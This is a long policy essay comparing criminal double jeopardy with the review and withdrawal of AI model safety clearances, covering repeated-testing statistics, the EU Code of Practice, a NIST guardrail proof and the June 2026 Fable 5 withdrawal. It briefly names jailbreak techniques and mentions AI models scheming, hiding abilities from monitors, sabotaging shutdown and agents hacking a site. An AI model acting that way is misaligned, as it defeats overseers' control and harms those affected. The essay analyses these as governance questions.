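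Parkinson does not think the added risk of convicting an innocent person counts against a retrial on new evidence, because only one retrial is possible, the new evidence changes the odds, and nobody can measure how often juries convict innocent people. The Scottish Law Commission accepts that repeating a fallible process must produce more errors, but it too finds the argument unpersuasive, given the other safeguards in a criminal trial.

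The argument is stronger for AI models. Reviewers can rerun a test as often as they like, and they can estimate its rate of false alarms by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. Suppose that a model is safe and that each test has a fixed chance of wrongly failing it, independent of the other tests. The chance of at least one false alarm then grows as follows:

| Number of tests | 5% chance of a false alarm per test | 1% chance of a false alarm per test |
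|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 46% | 11% |
| 60 (monthly for five years) | 95% | 45% |

If one failed test were enough to withdraw a model, monthly tests that wrongly fail a safe model 5% of the time would give it little better than an even chance of staying in use for a year.

Real tests are not fully independent. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people reviewed an automated grader's disagreements with human labels and confirmed eight cases in which the grader had reported a jailbreak that had not happened, and 58 in which it had missed a real one. A grader may well make the same mistake each time it sees the same answer, so repeating an identical test adds less risk than the table suggests. The table is most accurate when every review uses new questions, which is also when people learn the most from a review.

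Developers can exploit the same arithmetic by testing one version after another until a bad one passes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies the formula to this error. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) reports a simulation with 100 candidate models, each slightly worse than the permitted limit. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Making the test stricter to allow for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. Anyone who objects to unlimited retesting by regulators should also object to unlimited retesting by developers before release.

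Statisticians can also allow for repeated checks on a single model by using an "anytime-valid" test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) explains that such a test keeps its guarantee against false alarms however often someone looks at the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) outlines one way to build the test, as a series of bets. The reviewer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, as results arrive, that the model's rate of harmful answers is above the level in its clearance. The reviewer may never bet more than they have, and no bet may have a positive expected profit if the model is as safe as claimed. Under those rules, a mathematical result called Ville's inequality guarantees that a reviewer who raises the alarm only at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever failing a safe model, even if they check every day for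 years. The drawback is that this method usually takes longer to detect a real problem than a single test planned in advance.

This remedy works only if the clearance states an acceptable rate of harm, and many do not. It also does not help when people search for a jailbreak until they find one. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly give one in a million attempts. If the clearance accepted that rate, a single harmful answer does not show that the clearance was wrong.

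A test can also clear an unsafe model. According to a calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 73.1% chance of getting through a public test of 313 prompts without a single harmful answer. Cutting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the largest public test in the paper contains. This does not mean that most clearances are wrong, because developers run much bigger private searches, but a clean result from a short test is a poor reason to treat a clearance as final. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), every model looked safe when researchers sampled each prompt only three times, and the estimates kept shifting as they added more samples.

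Repetition can solve the problem if reviewers combine the results. Twelve monthly tests of 313 new prompts come to 3,756 prompts, and the model with a harm rate of one in a thousand has about a 2% chance of getting through all of them without a harmful answer. Reviewers can easily combine twelve sets of test results, whereas a court has no way to combine the findings of twelve juries. The false-alarm argument therefore rules out withdrawing a model over a single failed test, but it is not a reason to stop testing.

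### Who gains from a careless first assessment

Lawyers disagree about how much finality encourages police to prepare properly the first time. Jeremy Roberts QC told the Law Commission that he could not imagine detectives neglecting a serious case because they might get another try. But the Scottish Law Commission cites research by David Rudstein, an American law professor, in which a number of veteran police officers said they would be more willing to wrap up a case early if a retrial were possible. The Scottish commissioners thought that nobody could prove the point either way, but that rules requiring good work could only help.

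For AI, the argument for finality is strongest when a public body grants the clearance. A government office that can reopen a clearance at will may approve a model after a hurried check and plan to catch problems later. If it had only one chance, it would have to insist on enough time and access before release. Developers might dislike this, because an assessor who cannot correct a mistake has every reason to be slow and strict.

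In a criminal case the police investigate the defendant, but for most current AI clearances the developer assesses its own model and benefits if the clearance stands. A strict finality rule would therefore reward developers for shallow testing, because nobody could challenge a cleared model over the faults the tests missed.

A supporter could limit finality to clearances based on thorough testing by an independent body, but the rule would still harm people who were not at fault. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee objected to barring retrials after poor police work because the guilty person would gain and the victim's family would suffer for the police's mistake. The Law Commission accepted this point in part, so it did not make diligence an absolute condition. With an AI model, the public would go on bearing the risk because an assessor had been careless. There are more direct ways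 to encourage a good first assessment, such as publishing the tests or penalising an assessor who skipped them, so the incentive argument is a poor reason to leave a dangerous model in use.

### Selective and retaliatory withdrawal

The argument about state power applies much better to AI models. Paul Roberts describes the double jeopardy rule as a limit on what the state may do. On that view, the rule does not depend on whether a model has rights or feelings.

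A government that can reopen any clearance at any time has leverage over the developer in every other dispute. Officials who resent a company's public criticism or its refusal of a contract could find a safety reason to act against it, because researchers can usually find some weakness in a frontier model. Officials could also restrict one company's model over a jailbreak that works on a competitor's too. The threat of action alone may be enough to sway a developer, as OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests.

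Official assurances strengthen the case for finality. If prosecutors promise not to charge someone, the courts will hold them to it. The campaign group Liberty complained to the Law Commission that the Commission's proposals would make a jury's acquittal weaker protection than a prosecutor's promise. Anthropic makes a comparable complaint about the assurances it says it received before the June 2026 order. Officials who gave an assurance should at least have to explain what has changed, even though an assurance cannot make a dangerous model safe.

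A government could also change the test after seeing the results. People who replied to the Law Commission feared that a future government might change the rules of evidence to convict someone a jury had already acquitted. The Commission found this a little far-fetched but agreed to exclude evidence that a later change in the law had made admissible. Parliament then left that limit out. Safety tests are even easier to change than rules of evidence. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of systems that estimate a speaker's age from their voice, counting refusals differently changed one rate from 14.7% to 80.1%. An official who could choose the counting method afterwards could strongly influence the result, so reviewers should decide how to score a test before they run it.

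One objection is that withdrawing a product is not a punishment. An acquitted person has a right to liberty and to the presumption of innocence, but a company has no comparable right to keep selling a dangerous product. The objection holds when officials act on real safety concerns, but a government that uses a safety power to retaliate against a company is punishing it. Requiring officials to publish their evidence and treat competing models alike would make retaliation much harder, while leaving them free to act on a real danger. The risk of retaliation still supports finality as a restraint on governments, but it gives no reason to stop a developer from reopening its own clearance.

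### A past act and a forecast

A jury decides whether someone did a particular thing on a particular occasion, and later events cannot change whether they did it. A clearance is mostly a forecast of how a model will behave once millions of people use it, some in ways the testers never thought of. The model's first months in use test that forecast directly. Evidence about a model often improves with time, whereas in old criminal cases witnesses die and memories fade.

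English law does not treat forecasts as final, even when someone's liberty is at stake. The authorities accept some risk to the public when they release a prisoner on licence, and they can recall the prisoner if the risk later looks too high. A clearance resembles release on licence more than an acquittal. For the same reason, the English limit of one application per acquittal would be reckless here. If the first attempt to reopen a clearance failed, the model would have to stay in use whatever was discovered later.

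A finality rule would protect only the model that was cleared, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a service still uses that model. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* recommends treating a certification as "perishable", partly because a provider can replace the model behind a service without notice. Customers who do not know whether the model has changed have to test it again to find out, so regular testing makes sense even for people who would protect the clearance of an unchanged model.

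Reliance and the danger of retaliation still justify a presumption that a clearance stands until someone produces evidence against it on grounds published in advance, but they do not justify keeping it in force once that evidence shows a serious danger. Only a clearance's findings about the past should be truly final, namely whether the developer tested the model properly, reported the results honestly and had good reason to release it. If someone later discovers an attack that nobody could have foreseen, the developer may have to restrict the model, but a regulator should not fine the developer for the original release. Without that protection, a developer would have good reason to stop looking for faults in its released models.

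## The case for reviewing every deployed model continuously

In safety engineering, the argument that a system is safe has to hold for as long as the system runs, and the people responsible have to keep checking that it does. On this view, a clearance is only the latest result of that checking and can never be final. Many safety engineers would therefore reject even a presumption that a clearance stands until someone produces evidence against it.

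The case for continuous review is especially strong for frontier models, because a model can become more dangerous without changing. A safeguard that stopped every jailbreak known in March may fail against one published in June. Attackers can also use newer models to search for weaknesses in older ones.

### How a safety argument goes out of date

Engineers use the term "defeater" for anything that casts doubt on a claim in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers searched for defeaters in an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers spent about a day a week on the search for three months, with little help from the company.

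DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers disputed the first step by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. A model with similar access might therefore do severe harm without being stealthy, so Gemini's poor stealth scores are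 less reassuring than DeepMind supposed.

Both accidents happened before DeepMind wrote its safety case. The reviewers' point would probably fail in New South Wales, where evidence counts as new only if reasonable diligence would not have found it the first time. A safety engineer would find that rule baffling, since a flaw in the argument matters whenever someone notices it. The accidents are a good reason to redo the argument, but they are not evidence that Gemini can scheme, so they are a poor reason to withdraw the model.

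The reviewers also recommend that a developer justify how long its safety case will remain valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind's argument depends on the model lacking situational awareness and the abilities behind stealth, but DeepMind is working to increase situational awareness and some of those other abilities because they make a product more useful. For a model that has not changed, a list of behaviours seems more useful than an expiry date, because the developer would know what to look for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on this safety case when it deployed Gemini, so their criticisms do not show that the company was wrong to clear the model.

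### What the EU Code requires after release

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to putting the engineers' view into regulation. Its safety chapter, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page, starts from the principle that developers should assess risks continuously, before and after release. The Code has developers monitor a released model all the time, for example through user feedback or rewards for reported faults, and run light automated tests at points they choose in advance. But they repeat the full assessment only if there is a reason to.

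Measure 7.2 requires a developer to name some of those reasons before release. In its Model Report, the developer must state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for finding the model's risks acceptable would no longer hold. It must also give that justification in detail, including the safety margin, and explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

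OpenAI cleared Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity because it judged the safeguards sufficient, so an obvious condition for that justification to fail would be that outsiders repeatedly get past them. A developer that says in advance what evidence would change its mind, which no jury has to do, will find it harder to explain that evidence away later. But the Code requires only that a developer's risk tiers be measurable, and does not require the same of these conditions. A developer could write that its justification fails if safeguards become "significantly less effective", and nobody could say when that had happened.

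**Measure 7.6** requires an update to the Model Report whenever the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds, and they mix reopenings with re-assessments after a change:

| Example in Measure 7.6 | Reopening, or re-assessment after a change? |
|---|---|
| A condition stated under Measure 7.2 has come about | Either, depending on the condition |
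| The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed or will change materially, for example through further training or new tools | Re-assessment after a change |
| Its use, or the way other systems build it in, has changed or will change materially | Re-assessment after a change |
| Serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar one | Reopening |
| New developments undermine the earlier tests, materially improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate | Reopening |

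Two of these go well beyond anything in Part 10. An incident involving a competitor's model can be enough if the models are similar. So can a big improvement in testing methods, even if nobody has yet used the new method on the deployed model. In an English murder case, a better DNA test would not be enough until a laboratory had used it on an exhibit and obtained a result.

To make an update, the developer must repeat the full assessment, although it can keep any parts that are still sound, and record what changed and why. If it no longer finds the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to make them acceptable before continuing, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

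The deadlines depend on what prompted the update. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The Code sets much stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer normally has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so it could report a breach within a week and then take months to decide whether the breach undermined the clearance. Once the developer has confirmed an update, it has five business days to show the update to the AI Office. It can have up to 15 more if it supplies an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

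Separately, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Any one of three exceptions removes this duty:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk identified

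Because of its exception for unchanged models, the Code sets no compulsory timetable for fully reviewing them. A model overtaken by a newer one can also fall outside the six-month rule while hospitals and businesses still rely on it. For these models, a full review depends on somebody noticing that the justification has been undermined. The Code therefore requires continuous monitoring but not continuous reopening, which puts it closer to a rule of finality with exceptions than its opening principle suggests.

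### Enforcement since August 2026

No revised version of the Code seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A review two years after publication would fall in July 2027.

Enforcement, however, has begun. The AI Office gained its powers over these models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how the companies changed their risk assessments in response. That last question matters for Measure 7.6,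 because a developer that leaves its assessment unchanged after an incident may not have taken the incident seriously enough.

The Commission first has to hear about an incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents acting out of control hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report of that incident but may not require reports of similar ones in future. An unreported near miss could still be a ground for updating a Model Report, but the developer might be the only one who knows about it.

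Officials have also filled in details without changing the text. In July, the AI Office and the companies that signed the Code discussed how information about models' real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. At the end of October, the Commission published a report on interpreting the Code's rules about responsibility for risk within a company.

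### Reviews at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Anthropic has the clearest timetable. In February 2026 it committed to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these reports and describes them as an account of the models' safety at the time of publication. As written, the commitment goes further than the Code because it includes models that have not changed.

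In practice Anthropic gives newer models far more attention. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned models concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and covers all the others in about a page. This is reasonable if the older models are weaker, but a page is too short to re-examine each clearance. The chapter also lists ways its conclusions could be wrong, for example if models have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. The list could easily become the kind of conditions Measure 7.2 requires if Anthropic said what evidence would show that each had come true.

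Google DeepMind's testing interval serves a different purpose. The external reviewers of its safety case explain that the company sets an alert threshold somewhat below each dangerous level of ability. If a model stays under the threshold, DeepMind assumes that other models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level too. The interval therefore limits how long DeepMind can rely on one model's results to judge later models, but it does not commit the company to testing the old model again.

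*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported at the end of July that OpenAI had explained how its safety work fits the EU Code, so the grounds in Measure 7.6 are a fair standard for judging the company. OpenAI also has a procedure for reproducing and fixing newly found jailbreaks, but a company can fix jailbreaks without checking whether the original clearance still holds. It could fix fifty, for example, without asking whether that was more than it had expected.

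### The NIST proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves something much narrower than the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) claimed in June 2026, when it appeared to offer mathematical support for continuous review. NIST said that the proof, by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, and that developers should therefore abandon "one and done" security.

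Vassilev's argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints x", where x is a prompt that the guardrails block. Vassilev first assumes that prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many blocked prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

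Suppose an automatic checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a prompt x with a valid proof, and print x. The program needs a fixed amount of code, c bits, plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If c is 10,000 and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It prints x, but the checker verified that no program shorter than a million bits does. This is a contradiction, so for large n no reliable checker can verify any statement of this kind, even though infinitely many of them are true.

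The proof does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. For example, a guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite, and nothing gets past it. The result is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail does not need to determine, and the prompts in the proof are ones that the guardrails already block. Vassilev would need to show that any guardrails loose enough for ordinary users must also let something harmful through, and he does not attempt this.

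A second version of the proof accounts for the maximum prompt length of real models. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could check them all. Vassilev replies that there are not enough resources on Earth to do so, which is true but shows only that the check is impractical. This version also has a gap, because in one of its two cases the unverifiable statement is false, so being unable to verify it is not a limitation.

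*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, but it may still be possible to prove something about a particular program. So neither paper shows that a given model's clearance must eventually fail.

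NIST may still be right in practice. Vassilev lists many ways of hiding a harmful request, such as wrapping it in fiction, escalating gradually over a conversation, or drawing a forbidden word with keyboard symbols. He also cites experiments in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. But even if the proof showed everything NIST says it does, it would not be a reason to update the guardrails, because the updated set would also be finite and have the same weakness.

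The better argument for updating is economic. Each fix forces attackers to find a new attack, and Vassilev hopes to make the search cost more than they can afford. NIST's announcement recommends constant testing, continuous updates, and preparation to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, and the paper gives it measured support, stating that new rules make an attacker's task more difficult and that adding newly discovered attacks to them "may be effective".

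If every model has undiscovered jailbreaks, an assessor should assume so when granting clearance. A newly found jailbreak would then count against the clearance only if it were easier to find, or more harmful, than the assessor had allowed for.

### Objections to continuous review

The labor required is a fair objection to repeating a full assessment continuously. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one model and one kind of risk. At that rate, a company with five models and four kinds of risk would need 80 person-months for each round, although later rounds could reuse much of the work. The Code avoids most of this labor by requiring a full assessment only when there is a reason for one.

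Automation should also make routine testing cheaper. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to search for jailbreaks and compared it with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. The goal was for the system to match the hundreds of bounty participants combined, and Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. The comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, so it does not show that automation can do the rest of a safety review.

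The final Code also partly addresses Microsoft's complaint about six-monthly reports on safety frameworks by requiring developers to assess their frameworks once a year, or sooner if there are grounds for it. The remaining paperwork has some value, because a dated record of each change lets a later reviewer see what the developer believed at the time.

A more serious problem is that developers judge themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that outsiders can see little of how developers respond to worrying biological findings, before or after release. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, makes the same complaint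 about the Code's most demanding duties and calls for the EU to be able to check what companies declare.

The Code provides some protection against self-serving judgements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a developer must assign, including monitoring how the company manages risk and giving assurance that its methods are adequate. A developer can comply by giving the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. External evaluation is the more promising protection. Developers must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business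 days. An evaluator can therefore make the evidence public, but the developer still decides what it means for the clearance.

Continuous review also lets a developer relax its standards. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but they make it hard to tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the standard changed. Some companies' frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let them change their approach if a competitor releases something more dangerous. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories in July that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A reviewer should apply the standard from the original clearance before any new one.

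Users have a different worry, that a clearance under constant review gives them no assurance the model will still be cleared next month. But a hospital is more likely to lose a model suddenly if nobody looks for problems until one causes a scandal. Regular monitoring can catch a fault while a small restriction is still enough to deal with it. The conditions stated under Measure 7.2 would also help if customers could read them. At present the developer sends them to the AI Office, and the public may get no more than a summary of the Model Report. Publishing the conditions, except where they would help an attacker, would give users most of the predictability they want from finality.

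### "Materially undermined" and "new and compelling"

"Materially undermined" is a much easier test to meet than Part 10's. Part 10 requires new evidence that points strongly towards the acquitted person's guilt, while Measure 7.6 requires only evidence that damages the reasons for thinking the model safe. If a developer discovers that a model's training data included the answers to an important safety test, the test no longer supports the clearance. The justification may well be materially undermined, even though the discovery does not show that the model is dangerous. The tests differ because prosecutors must prove guilt, whereas a developer must justify its own decision to release the model.

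The required level of certainty is also lower. The Court of Appeal must find the evidence reliable, substantial and highly probative, while a developer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been undermined. The developer's evidence need not be new, because Measure 7.6 covers any reason to think that the assessment was materially inaccurate. A mistake in reading the original results would be enough, whereas a jury's mistake leaves an acquittal intact.

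The Code's test can be easier to meet because meeting it has smaller consequences. A successful application under Part 10 cancels the acquittal and sends a person back to trial, and prosecutors can apply only once. An update under Measure 7.6 starts an assessment that may leave the model unchanged, and the developer can repeat it as often as necessary. The closest English equivalent is the test for reinvestigating an acquitted person, where the police need new evidence or reasonable grounds to expect some. But the Director of Public Prosecutions applies that test and loses nothing if the investigation goes ahead. Under Measure 7.6 the developer applies the test to itself, so it may seldom find the test met, even though the standard is low.

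## The case for immediate withdrawal by government, and the June 2026 test

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer judges whether new evidence has undermined its model's clearance, and it can take months to decide. Some people think this is too slow for the worst dangers and that the developer shouldn't be the one to decide. A company that has just launched its best product has a strong incentive to call a finding minor. If someone has found a way to make the model help them break into hospital networks, the break-ins can begin the same day. These critics argue that a government must be able to take the model down before settling what the evidence proves.

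Rough arithmetic supports this. Let p be the probability that the evidence shows a real danger, H the harm the model would do each day it stays up if the danger is real, and C the daily cost to users and the developer of taking it down. A day's suspension is worth it whenever p × H is greater than C. If H were $1 billion and C were $20 million (both figures are invented), any chance of real danger above 2% would justify a suspension. No English court would quash an acquittal on evidence that weak, but a second murder trial is a far greater burden than a day without a particular model.

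However, H has to be the harm this model adds. If attackers can get the same help from another model that stays on the market, H is close to zero, and even conclusive evidence would not justify a suspension. Much of the argument about the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is about whether attackers could get the same help from other models.

Some people who considered that withdrawal a serious mistake still want the government to have the power to withdraw models. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was a real jailbreak but says the White House "absolutely needs" to be able to take a model offline.

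### Proposals for a power to block or withdraw

The best-known proposal came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 10 June 2026, two days before the government acted against the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fail high safety standards. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks, and the law would have to protect companies against political favouritism.

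The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more cautious than the word "reversed" suggests. Under the main option it offers legislators, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, or if the independent evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The usual remedies would be fines and a ban on releasing further models, with restrictions on a model already in use reserved for "extreme cases".

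Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. It might have to sue for every remedy, though it could take provisional measures against imminent catastrophe, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another limit would stop the agency from acting on "its own assessment of risk". If a customer found a dangerous bypass a week after launch, officials would have to show that the original evaluation was inadequate, or wait for the developer or its evaluator to acknowledge the danger in an assessment, and developers would have to publish risk reports only every six months. This limit protects companies well against arbitrary officials, but it makes the power to reopen a clearance nearly useless when evidence turns up suddenly.

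Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposed thresholds weaken that charge a little, since the rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, complains instead that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI as well as its deployment. Withdrawal does leave the model on the company's servers, so it offers little protection if the model is dangerous to its own developer.

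OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require the most capable models to go through an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, before release, once CAISI has enough staff and computing power. CAISI's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's blueprint, identifies this as the sharpest difference from Anthropic's proposal.

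OpenAI's blueprint also provides for incident reports and periodic outside assessments after release, but CAISI could not order a withdrawal based on either. If CAISI, a government laboratory, publicly called a model unsafe, hospitals and banks might drop it, but the warning would not stop a criminal who wanted the model because it was unsafe.

The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It wants these checks to apply whatever legal authority the president uses, so that officials can't avoid the limits in a new AI law by using an older law written for another purpose. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy, and to giving such a power to a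 president with a record of punishing opponents.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July and sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, shows what an emergency power might look like in law. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. The Secretary would have five days to answer the request, and an unanswered request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Congress would receive a report on every order.

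Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argue that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. The bill would provide that guarantee, but its emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred outside testing. Qualifying incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or escaping its developer's control, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A researcher's discovery that criminals could misuse a model does not qualify. The bill is therefore much better suited to a model that misbehaves on its own than to one with flawed safeguards, and it would not have authorised the order of June 2026.

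### Objections to giving government the power

The Cato Institute expects that any agency that decides when models are safe will end up serving the largest companies or punishing politically disfavoured ones. It thinks the temptation to retaliate is especially strong with AI because models produce speech. Lyons (2026) predicts in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. The James Madison Institute warns that even a well-meant "regulatory choke point" becomes a political tool for the next administration. It would rather rely on developers voluntarily sharing models with CAISI.

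These critics were mostly concerned with approval before release. A power to withdraw models afterwards would not delay launches, so part of their argument about innovation does not apply. Their argument about retaliation becomes stronger, though, because officials could choose when to act, and a company with millions of dependent customers has more to lose than one with an unreleased product. Foreign customers also have to worry about losing access. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut them off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

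The American government withdrew two models without any new power, using export control law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Cato calls this informal route worse in some ways than formal licensing, and wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits. Anyone who opposes a new power has to explain how they would stop officials from improvising one.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general release with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests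 that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic says it warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

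Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to say that the new models could be jailbroken (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. A person familiar with its discussions said the company was responding to a request from the administration for feedback, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials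 asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help check the finding. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that the agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails.

Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly (Fortune (2026)). A few days later, a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the demand came without any earlier sign that officials saw Fable as a threat to national security, and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

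At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This one barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

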